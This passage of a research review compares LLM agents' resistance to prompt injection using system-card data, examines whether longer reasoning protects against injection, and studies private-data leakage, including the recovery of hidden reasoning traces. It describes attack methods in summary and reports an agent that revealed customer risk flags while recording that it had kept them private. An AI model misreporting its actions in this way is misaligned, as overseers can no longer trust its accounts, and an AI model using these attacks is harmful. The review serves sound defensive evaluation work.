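If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of situations the agent might face, up to 2.3% of such situations could still be vulnerable despite the result of zero. Anthropic also doesn't report giving the red-teamers a chance to revise their attacks against auto mode. Attacks written to fool a model may be easy for a filter to catch, and an attacker who knew about the filter would write them differently.

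The same kind of safeguard can work much less well in other settings. In computer use with thinking on, probes reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 only from 7.1% to 5.1%, and Anthropic found no significant change in the share of scenarios where an attack succeeded within 200 attempts. Anthropic's first browser safeguards were also weak. In tests of Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the first safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

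VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's own products include these safeguards, but developers don't get them when they build software on the model through its API (programming interface). A company building its own email or browser agent on Opus 4.8 should therefore start from the 31.5% or 17.8% figure, depending on the mode, and test how much its own safeguards reduce it.

### Separating the new generation from the thinking mode

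Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 took the same tests in both modes, which allows a comparison between the effects of changing the model and changing the mode. The next table gives changes in the attack success rate per attempt without safeguards, in percentage points. A minus sign means fewer successful attacks.

| Work | From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, thinking on | From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, thinking off | Turning thinking on in Opus 4.8 | Turning thinking on in Opus 5 |
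|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −6.5 | −17.0 | −10.4 | +0.2 |
| Computer use | −6.6 | −5.8 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Browser | −27.8 | −13.5 | +13.7 | −0.6 |

The newer model was safer in every comparison, including with thinking off, so the gain can't come mainly from reasoning during the attack. It presumably comes from training, which may itself have involved reasoning.

Choosing the wrong mode for the job could matter about as much as using the older model in Opus 4.8, but it hardly mattered in these tests of Opus 5. The computer-use difference comes from about 15 successful attempts with thinking on and 11 with it off, out of 2,800 in each mode, all in a single scenario.

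The Sonnet models show a similar jump in resistance. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it named prompt injection as an area of particular improvement over Sonnet 4.6. In the browser test with thinking on, the attack success rate fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.93% for Sonnet 5. For each model, the rates with thinking on and off differ by less than four percentage points.

But a newer model isn't always safer. With thinking on, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 2.3% of coding attempts and 0.46% of computer-use attempts, and both figures rose to about 7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an attack less often, and considers this a better balance between resistance and false alarms. In the browser, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against Mythos Preview with thinking on and 29.7% against its successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic gives no such explanation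 for that increase.

The size of the gains is also uncertain, because the newest models faced attacks developed against older ones. For coding, Gray Swan trained Shade on a previous set of Claude models and then used it on the latest. The browser attacks came from red-teamers who worked against Opus 4.7. This puts Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage and could make Opus 5 look more resistant than it is, because nobody had searched for its weaknesses.

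Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack in February, with thinking on or off. By May, Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of Shade on several models, including Opus 4.6, but the May card has no result for Opus 4.6 against it. The zeros in the table may therefore reflect the limits of the February attacker, as the earlier zero for Opus 4.5 in computer use did.

### The July comparison between developers

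Anthropic's card for Opus 5 compares the model with those of other companies on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. The benchmark follows the Arena competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, but has 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. The attacker's goals include stealing private data, destroying data and making payments.

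People in the new competition wrote attacks against frontier models. Anthropic reports results for 1,130 of these attacks, selected because they worked well across several targets. The table gives the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Fable 5 figure comes from The Decoder, and the rest come from the card.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
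| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Fifteen attempts against Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, that rate would be about 38%, so Sol's weaknesses, like those of Opus 4.5, are probably concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

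The test has only 28 scenarios, so small gaps mean little. Muse Spark and Sol differ by about one scenario, and their order could easily change on another set. The gap between either of them and Opus 5 is four or five scenarios, which is harder to attribute to chance. Luna's rate is equivalent to about 12 of the 28 scenarios.

Every model in the comparison had thinking turned on, so the ranking can't show whether reasoning helps. Among these reasoning models, results on the same attacks differed by a factor of more than 20.

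Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include filters. Filters would normally make a model look safer, so they are unlikely to explain Claude's lead. They could affect how the other models rank against each other, since some companies may filter more than others. Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but doesn't treat its result as directly comparable, because the participants had developed some of their attacks against that model.

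The larger problem is that the benchmark's attacks are static. A single attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on this benchmark. In the browser test, where red-teamers had refined their attacks against the model's predecessor, the figure was 31.5%. The benchmark doesn't include browser use, which may account for part of the difference.

Static and adaptive tests can rank models in opposite orders. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the IPI benchmark (2.6% versus 5.9%), but in the browser, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 about 30 times as often as against Sonnet 5. A company that used the IPI results to choose between them for a browser agent would have picked the weaker model.

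### What other developers leave out

OpenAI published one figure for GPT-5.5, according to VentureBeat. It measures resistance to known attacks delivered through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as a mailbox. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 with thinking. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI gave no results for an adaptive attacker or for repeated attempts.

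The 0.963 score converts to a 3.7% attack success rate, but this can't be compared with Anthropic's 31.5%. The 0.963 comes from a test of familiar attacks on connectors, while Anthropic's test used new attacks in a browser. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 faced the same attacks in the IPI benchmark, GPT-5.5 was more vulnerable.

Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no attack success rate. Meta published figures for its safeguards instead of its models. Two of those safeguards, PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck, together reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. VentureBeat's comparison of developers' disclosures covers Meta's Llama models but not Muse Spark. It also predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it doesn't show what the two companies disclose about those models.

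Anthropic's reporting has gaps too. The company gives no thinking-off results for Mythos 5 or for any model on the IPI benchmark. It doesn't separate attacks that steal data from those that delete files or spend money, so its cards don't show how often an agent leaks private data under attack. It also doesn't report how often each model completed the user's task alongside the attack rates, so overcaution could explain some of the resistance.

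### Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The system card's executive summary makes the slightly more cautious claim that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test Anthropic reports.

A model can become better at resisting prompt injection while becoming more willing to follow malicious requests from its own user. Opus 5.5 refused such requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated in its coding and computer-use tests.

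Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the model's thinking cannot be switched off, so nobody can repeat the on/off comparison with it. Developers can only adjust how much effort it applies.

Anthropic's smaller Haiku 5.5 followed in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of attacks in graphical computer use.

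### How far outsiders have checked the results

A company that tests its own product can choose which tests to run, when to replace them and which results to put in the summary. Anthropic replaced ART with the IPI benchmark after its models came close to the best possible ART score. It had a good technical reason, since a test that nearly every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic has also published unflattering results, including the regression from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

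Outsiders took part in several of the tests. Gray Swan ran ART and did not show Anthropic the scenarios, which makes it hard to train a model for the test. Gray Swan also hosted a one-week bug bounty for the Opus 4.8 card. Experts competed for prizes in 12 scenarios without being told which model they were attacking. The Claude models ran at high thinking effort without extra safeguards. Opus 4.8 did better than comparable models from other companies but worse than Opus 4.7. Anthropic was still setting up a bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

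These checks are not fully independent, because Gray Swan is Anthropic's partner and supplies the Shade attacker. Claude models also took the top places on the b3 benchmark, which offers some separate support, but those models were from the 4.5 generation. Anthropic lists METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested Opus 5.5 before release, but that doesn't establish that either tested its resistance to prompt injection.

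## Does longer reasoning give more protection?

In two studies from 2025, models that reasoned for longer followed fewer planted instructions. Both studies used simple tests on models that newer ones have since replaced. When researchers varied the reasoning effort of a 2026 model on an agent benchmark, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points. Longer reasoning can also make a system less safe if outsiders can read the reasoning trace, or if the model can call tools while it reasons.

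### OpenAI's experiments on o1

The claim that more reasoning protects a model comes largely from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. They varied inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers rather than during training, by requesting different levels of reasoning effort. They did not train the models against the attacks.

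In the injection test, the model received a factual question and a web page that contained the answer. The page also contained planted instructions to output one particular word instead. The attack worked better when the page had more of these instructions and worse when the model reasoned for longer. In most settings, enough reasoning brought the attack's success rate to zero.

In a second version, the model read a series of web results, and only the last one contained an injection. Attack success again approached zero once compute passed a threshold. Raising the number of injections from 1 to 256 made little difference, perhaps because other messages often came between the injected page and the final answer.

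Making a model output the wrong word is very different from making an agent steal data. The planted text had nothing to do with the user's question, so a model that thought for a while had a good chance of noticing it. An instruction that looks like a routine part of the job is harder to notice.

Zaremba and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, though not on the web pages. In one test, the model had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. Another language model wrote the attacks, with up to 25 attempts and feedback on each failure. These attacks also succeeded less often when the target model reasoned more.

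Forty people then tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were almost the same, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, so the benefit did not rise steadily with reasoning effort. These attacks were jailbreaks, and the result may not carry over to prompt injections.

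### Where more reasoning did not help o1

More reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous, because a model can't reason its way to the right decision if the rules don't settle the case. In one test, the attacker rephrased harmful requests to look innocent and usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules, since some of the answers arguably broke no rule.

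A little more reasoning sometimes helped the attacker. When attackers tried to make the model multiply its correct answer by seven, they failed at very low compute, succeeded more often as compute rose, and failed again as it rose further. The model apparently needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions.

An attacker may also be able to make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less, and attacks that included it succeeded more often. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Requesting high reasoning effort does not guarantee that the model will use it, but a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.

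The most important limitation for prompt injection is that more compute may not help a model separate instructions from data. Zaremba and colleagues list this ability among several things a model needs to respond safely, along with knowledge of the rules that apply. They claim only that more compute helps a model apply rules it already knows to unfamiliar cases. In the arithmetic test, the prompt marked exactly which text to ignore, but an email assistant's inbox has no such clear boundary.

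### Forcing open models to think longer

OpenAI gave few details of how it varied compute, and outsiders could not inspect the models. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) therefore ran similar tests on 12 open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters.

They controlled length with budget forcing, which limits the number of reasoning tokens. At the limit, the software ends the reasoning stage and prompts for a final answer. If the model ends its reasoning early, the software adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. The limits ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

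The injection test used 500 prompts, each with a task, some text to work on and an unrelated question planted in the text. In one example, the task was to explain a law, and the planted question was what books are made of. The model resisted if it did the task and ignored the question. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, ignored about 35% of the questions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000.

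The prompt told the model not to follow any instructions in the text. Wu and colleagues believe this warning is the main reason for the improvement, because models that reasoned for longer were better able to recognise and apply it. The test therefore does not show how much the extra reasoning would help without such a warning.

The budgets also make the effect of length harder to interpret. A model limited to 100 tokens has to answer after roughly a paragraph of reasoning, possibly before it has finished. Part of the gain from a larger budget may come from letting it finish, which would not mean that reasoning past its natural stopping point helps. The word "Wait" could also prompt the model to reconsider, which would change the content of its reasoning as well as the length.

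Simpler ways of using more compute seem to help less. *SecInfer* (2025) reports that existing methods, including asking a model to think step by step and having it revise its own answer, give only limited protection against injection.

Wu and colleagues found no clear benefit from longer reasoning against openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning budget. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) offer a possible reason in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They cut reasoning traces short at various points and sampled several answers from each point. After the first 20% of the trace, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Making the models think past their natural stopping point didn't change this. The four models tested were all open, and an injection may take more reasoning to assess than an openly harmful request does.

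### When a longer trace gives more chances to fail

In the results above, Wu and colleagues judged only the final answer. When they judged the reasoning trace instead, the same models scored much worse with longer reasoning. The table shows how the share of attacks resisted changed as the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The examples come from different models, so only the direction of change is comparable across columns.

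| Test | Judging the final answer | Judging the reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Question planted in a text | QwQ-32B: from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: from about 90% to below 20% |
| Attempt to extract a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B: from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: fell by roughly 60% |
| Harmful request | Qwen3-8B: stayed near 70% | Models generally: fell by 20% to 40% |

Wu and colleagues explain the decline with a probability argument. Suppose that some tokens are harmful, such as those that make up a password. A trace that contains a harmful token in its first 1,000 tokens also contains one in its first 2,000, so the chance of at least one can never fall as the trace grows. If each token has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it, then for a trace of L tokens

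chance of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

This is the same formula as for repeated attacks, but it counts tokens instead of attempts. If p is one in 10,000, the chance is 1% for 100 tokens, about 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000.

The formula's weak point is assuming that the risk per token never drops below p. A model that recognises an attack early might become much less likely to write anything harmful afterwards. If the risk started at one in 10,000 and halved after every 1,000 tokens, the total chance would stay below about 18% however long the trace became. The measured declines suggest that the risk did not fall this quickly in most of the models tested, but the formula alone can't establish that.

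A harmful token in the trace isn't always a successful attack, either. A model might write that books are made of paper and then decide to leave this out of its answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such failures matter less for prompt injection, where the attacker usually wants to change the final output. They matter much more if the attacker wants a secret and can read the trace, because the model can't take back what it has already shown. (How reasoning affects leaks of private data is the subject of the next section.)

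Hiding the trace reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which participants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. Each model revealed it at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Some models can call tools while reasoning, which creates a similar problem. If a model sends an email halfway through its reasoning and only then detects the attack, the email has already gone. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could write tool calls in their reasoning. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning resisted 100% of attacks with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87% with a budget of 8,000.

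The perfect score at 100 tokens may partly reflect how little room the model had to write a tool call. These models also had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning, and Wu and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. The experiment still shows why results for a final answer may not apply to an agent, because later reasoning that corrects a bad plan can't undo actions the agent has already taken.

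### A 2026 model at three effort settings

*Climbing the Hill* tests how reasoning effort affects GPT-5.6-Terra's resistance to prompt injection. The researchers trained a small language model to write injections by trial and error against Terra at medium effort. They then kept this attacker fixed and ran Terra at low, medium and high effort on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attack cases. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate for a single attempt, followed by the rate within 10 attempts, both in percent.

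| Effort | GitHub | Daily life | Shopping | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30.6 / 62.8 | 18.3 / 44.5 | 9.4 / 38.3 | 19.4 / 48.4 |
| Medium | 29.2 / 58.3 | 17.9 / 45.0 | 7.9 / 31.7 | 18.3 / 45.0 |
| High | 31.4 / 61.1 | 15.1 / 41.0 | 6.7 / 28.9 | 17.6 / 43.6 |

Within 10 attempts, the attacker succeeded in about 27 fewer cases at high reasoning effort than at low. This suggests a small benefit, though some of it could be chance. The GitHub cases, which the attacker had trained on, showed no clear benefit. The largest drop was in the Slack setting of AgentDojo, where single attempts succeeded 63.1% of the time at low effort and 51.4% at high effort.

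The choice of model mattered far more than reasoning effort. At medium effort, the same attacker succeeded in 69.6% of single attempts against GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with 18.3% against Terra. Switching from Luna to Terra would probably give a company much more protection than raising Terra's effort would.

The kind of attack may explain why extra effort helped so little. The trained attacker rewrote the user's request so that the planted action looked like a required first step, and rarely told the agent to abandon the request. This resembles the ambiguous cases in OpenAI's experiments, where the model had no clear violation to find, however long it reasoned.

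*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes a more general explanation, that extra compute helps most when a model is already robust and the attack resembles the model's training data. If so, gains should be larger for a fairly resistant model such as Terra but smaller against unfamiliar attacks. The Terra result therefore neither supports nor refutes this explanation.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of reasoning length in a frontier agent. The low, medium and high effort settings are labels rather than token counts, and changing the setting could affect how a model reasons as well as how long. The attacker also trained only against medium effort, and one trained against high effort might find weaknesses that this one missed, which would shrink the benefit further.

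### Long reasoning can be a symptom

If agents that reason for longer comply with injections more often, that doesn't mean the longer reasoning causes them to comply. A confusing injection may make an agent reason for longer, and the confusion may also make it more likely to comply.

In OpenAI's paper, attacks generally succeeded less often when Zaremba and colleagues requested more reasoning effort. But within every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length.

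An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an agent receives equal numbers of clear and confusing injections.

| Injection | Low effort: tokens | Low effort: attack success | High effort: tokens | High effort: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 4% | 800 | 2% |
| Confusing | 1,600 | 40% | 3,200 | 20% |

Raising the effort setting halves the attack success rate for both kinds of injection. But within either setting, attacks succeed ten times as often in long runs as in short ones. Lowering the effort to avoid long runs would double the number of successful attacks.

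Zaremba and colleagues interpret the longest runs differently. They think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, and they warn that an attacker could cause this deliberately with a distracting problem. In that case, the long reasoning would be part of the cause. Their comparison can't separate the two explanations, because they observed the length of these runs rather than setting it.

Jia and colleagues found that runs in which the agent complied with the injection had longer reasoning, even among runs from the same starting point, so differences between injections can't fully explain the pattern. The agent may have been undecided in those runs, or it may have needed more words to plan the attacker's task as well as the user's. Jia and colleagues suggest, but haven't directly tested, that agents deliberate when an injection seems to come from the user because they then face two requests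 that both seem legitimate.

The link between long runs and hijacking in INFUSE has the same weakness, and it is based on the length of the whole run rather than the length of the reasoning. The INFUSE paper calls for controlled follow-up experiments. One such experiment would replay an agent's run up to the point where it reads an injection, randomly assign a reasoning budget, and record the agent's tool calls and final answer. Comparing several budgets above the agent's usual reasoning length would show whether extra reasoning helps or whether the agent only needs enough budget to finish reasoning.

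## Does reasoning change how much private data leaks?

In 2025 tests of open models, forcing a model to reason for longer made its answers reveal less private data but put more of it into the reasoning trace. Leakage studies from 2026 cover newer models and more realistic tasks, but the ones described here do not vary the reasoning.

Reasoning might raise or lower the risk that an attacker steals private data and the risk that the agent carelessly discloses it during ordinary work. It also creates a third risk, that an outsider obtains the reasoning trace, which may contain facts the agent kept out of its answer.

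### Ten reasoning models as personal assistants

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open reasoning models with seven standard models from the same families. Developers made most of the reasoning models by training standard models further, so the pairs are fairly well matched.

For the main test, the team invented 20 people with 26 facts each, such as age, phone number and health conditions. Each prompt gave the model one person's profile and a task, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, and asked for one of the facts. The eight tasks made 4,160 prompts in total. A request for someone's age is appropriate when booking a medical appointment but not when booking a restaurant table. The utility score is the share of appropriate requests that the model answered. The privacy score measures how often it revealed nothing inappropriate.

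The team also used AgentDAM, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites. It measures utility as the share of tasks completed and privacy as the share of tasks in which no action leaked sensitive data.

Each cell gives the standard model's score, then the reasoning model's, in percent.

| Standard model | Reasoning model | Questions: utility | Questions: privacy | Web tasks: utility | Web tasks: privacy |
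|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Llama-8B | 76.6 → 84.6 | 63.6 → 71.7 | 9.2 → 13.4 | 73.0 → 83.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Llama-70B | 60.4 → 85.3 | 97.7 → 88.8 | 20.7 → 30.9 | 93.8 → 94.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | R1-Qwen-14B | 67.7 → 81.7 | 90.1 → 88.4 | 6.8 → 23.0 | 77.6 → 89.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | R1-Qwen-32B | 54.8 → 75.8 | 94.7 → 91.5 | 24.5 → 31.1 | 88.4 → 89.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | 54.8 → 80.3 | 94.7 → 87.4 | 24.5 → 41.8 | 88.4 → 92.7 |
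| Qwen 2.5 32B | s1-32B | 54.8 → 76.8 | 94.7 → 85.5 | 24.5 → 22.8 | 88.4 → 91.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | s1.1-32B | 54.8 → 86.3 | 94.7 → 67.6 | 24.5 → 27.0 | 88.4 → 91.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 49.0 → 60.8 | 94.1 → 95.3 | 31.3 → 39.2 | 96.2 → 91.4 |
| Phi-4 mini | Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 78.2 → 41.6 | 58.4 → 89.1 | – | – |
| Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 52.7 → 87.4 | 89.5 → 68.5 | – | – |

On the questions, nine of the ten reasoning models were more useful than their standard counterparts, but seven were less private. Utility and privacy moved in opposite directions in eight of the ten pairs. Reasoning training may therefore have changed how willing the models were to share anything, as well as how well they judged each request. The clearest examples are the two Phi-4 pairs, where the smaller model became much more reluctant to share and the larger one shared much more freely.

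On the web tasks, by contrast, seven of the eight reasoning models tested were more private than their counterparts, though only two of the gains were statistically significant. Six of those seven also completed more tasks, so they weren't safer because they did less. The questions ask for a fact outright, while an agent on a website has to notice for itself that a detail doesn't belong in a form or a post. Green and colleagues don't establish whether this difference explains the result.

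The four reasoning models were all based on Qwen 2.5 32B, but their privacy scores on the questions ranged from 67.6% to 91.5%, so how a model learns to reason may matter as much for privacy as whether it reasons.

The team also tested two commercial models on 624 of the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 95.3% on utility and 76.1% on privacy, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.8% and 89.8%. Yet o4-mini leaked data only once in 3,000 runs of the OMNI-LEAK email attack, so a model that resists data theft may still reveal private information in other situations. All these scores are for 2025 models and are not estimates for current ones.

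### Twelve office jobs with no attacker

In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea reported a joint test of whether agents carelessly leak data during longer tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 routine scenarios, six from each institute. In one, the agent welcomes new employees using files that also contain their predecessors' passwords and health information. In others, it tells a customer where a delayed laptop is, moves software settings from a private repository to a public one, books a flight, or writes public help pages from internal support records.

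The scenarios cover five kinds of failure:

- not recognising sensitive data
- showing data to the wrong audience
- breaking an explicit data-handling rule
- collecting or passing on more than the job requires
- opening records outside the job

The institutes tested three unnamed large models, two closed (A and B) and one open (C). Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran every scenario ten times per model, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the user and judged the runs against a list of yes-or-no criteria for each scenario. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

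The table combines the two institutes' results. It excludes runs that hit a length limit. The safety column also excludes runs in which none of the safety criteria applied.

| Model | Every task criterion met | Every safety criterion met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| B | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| C | 52% | 45% | 22% |

The three models were about equally good at the work, but B handled data far more safely. Each model met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in every set of runs, so most unsafe runs were only partial failures, though one leaked detail can be enough to do harm.

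The agents usually protected obviously secret data, such as passwords. They did worse when a user pressed them. In the late-laptop scenario, the customer keeps asking who the supplier is and what it charges. Models A and C met every task criterion in Singapore's runs of this scenario, but none of their runs was fully safe. Agents also made mistakes when sensitivity depended on context, such as including a customer's access tokens in an email to a colleague. In a few runs, an agent guessed a new employee's email address instead of looking it up, which could send personal details to a stranger.

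Some agents also claimed to have done things they hadn't. In a refund scenario, one agent noted in its reasoning that the customer had internal risk flags that it must not reveal. It then listed the flags in its message to the customer and recorded that it had kept them private. The agent had reached the right conclusion but didn't follow it. We can't tell from a single run how common this is, but it resembles the case in which SmolLM3 dismissed a planted request as irrelevant and then transferred the money.

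All three agents reasoned in writing before each step, and the institutes didn't run them without it, so we can't tell from this test whether reasoning made them more careful. The surrounding software did affect the results. On Singapore's six scenarios, Model B met every criterion in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's.

### What attackers can get an agent to send

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of data an attacker can obtain. The researchers planted instructions in AgentDojo's banking setting that told the agent to email the attacker private details it had seen during its work. All six models they tested were standard ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

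When the attacker asked only for a password, Llama-4 was the only one of the six models that ever complied. When the attacker asked for other personal data, such as an account balance and an address, the attack succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama-4.

Models were more likely to leak a password when the attacker also asked for other details. When the attacker asked for a password and one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 18.75% of tests and Llama-4 in 12.5%, while the other four models never did. When the attacker asked for two other details, four of the six models leaked a password at least once. Many models sent the less sensitive details but not the password.

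Most of the models had an average attack success rate of around 20% over 16 banking tasks. On a larger set of 48 tasks, GPT-4o's rate was around 15%. These averages hide differences between types of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have looked immune if it had been tested only on requests for passwords, and almost defenceless if it had been tested only on requests for addresses. Any comparison between reasoning and standard models would therefore have to use requests for the same data.

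Stealing data also takes two steps, because the agent has to collect the data before sending it. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured each step in 128 data-theft cases on four newer models. The last column, calculated from its results, gives the share of successful collections after which the agent sent the data.

| Model | Collected the data | Collected and sent it | Sent, once collected |
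|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 22.7% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.5% | 60.2% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.0% | 44.5% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 89.8% | 90% |

GLM-5.1 usually did not collect the data, but when it did, it nearly always sent it. MiniMax-M2.7 collected the data three times as often but did not send it in about 40% of those cases. As in OMNI-LEAK, these figures do not distinguish refusals from technical failures. A reasoning stage might help prevent leaks at either step.

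### Private data in the reasoning trace

An agent that keeps a private fact out of its answer may still write it in its reasoning trace. Green and colleagues told reasoning models to replace private facts with placeholders in their traces. Seven of the eight models tested did so in about 1% of traces or fewer, and the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 5.4%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one private fact.

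The researchers read 100 of the traces that leaked data to find out why. In about three quarters of the leaks, the model had recalled the fact it was asked for. For example, when it was asked for the user's age, it wrote the age down before reasoning about whether to share it.

Sometimes the reasoning spills into the answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to tell a restaurant the user's age, then started reasoning again outside its trace and mentioned that the user was 41. On average, 5.55% of answers contained spilled reasoning, with a high of 26.4% for s1. The team detected spills by looking for phrases that typically open a trace, so these figures include some spills that didn't involve private data. Among answers that leaked private data, misjudging what the situation called for was a much more common cause (39.8%) than repeated reasoning (9.4%).

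An attacker can also ask the model for its reasoning trace. Green and colleagues compared a simple attack that extracts the trace with one that extracts the system prompt, which contained the user's profile. In 24.7% of cases on average, the extracted trace included at least one private fact that the extracted prompt did not.

Developers of commercial models usually hide a model's reasoning trace or show only a summary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send the customer's software the full trace in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found a way to recover the text of these encrypted traces.

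They applied it to 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, and recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained private data, but these came from 4.9% of the sessions. Some of the sessions were benchmark runs with invented people. The data recovered from real users' sessions included 62 API keys (codes that give software access to an online service), 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

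People who published these sessions could remove secrets from the visible text but could not check the encrypted part. Asking an agent to remove private data from a session could make the problem worse, because the agent often restated that data in its hidden reasoning.

Of the 704 private items the team recovered from real users' sessions, 64 (9%) did not appear in the visible conversation. The hidden traces therefore added modestly to what these users had already exposed, though they could still reveal a password that a user had deleted from the visible text. The counts are approximate because a language model labelled the private data and the team had no original traces to compare with the recovered text. However, the lengths of the recovered traces closely matched those reported by the companies' systems.

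The team tested the attacks in early July 2026 and reported them to the companies before publishing. The attacks later stopped working, and El Español's *Un grupo de expertos descifra los últimos modelos de razonamiento* (2026) reports that all three companies had added protections. Panfilov and colleagues still recommend deleting the encrypted blocks before publishing a session that involved private data. Other researchers continue to study the recovery of hidden traces, for example in *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026).

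### Experiments that change only the reasoning

Most of this evidence can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models. Alizadeh and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and neither the two institutes nor Chen and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning. Green and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect in three experiments.

One experiment used budget forcing, the method Wu and colleagues used to control reasoning length, on R1-Qwen-14B, QwQ-32B and R1-Llama-70B. Without a set budget, the models reasoned for about 350 tokens. Raising the budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens increased the privacy of their answers by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning traces that used private data rose by 12.35 points.

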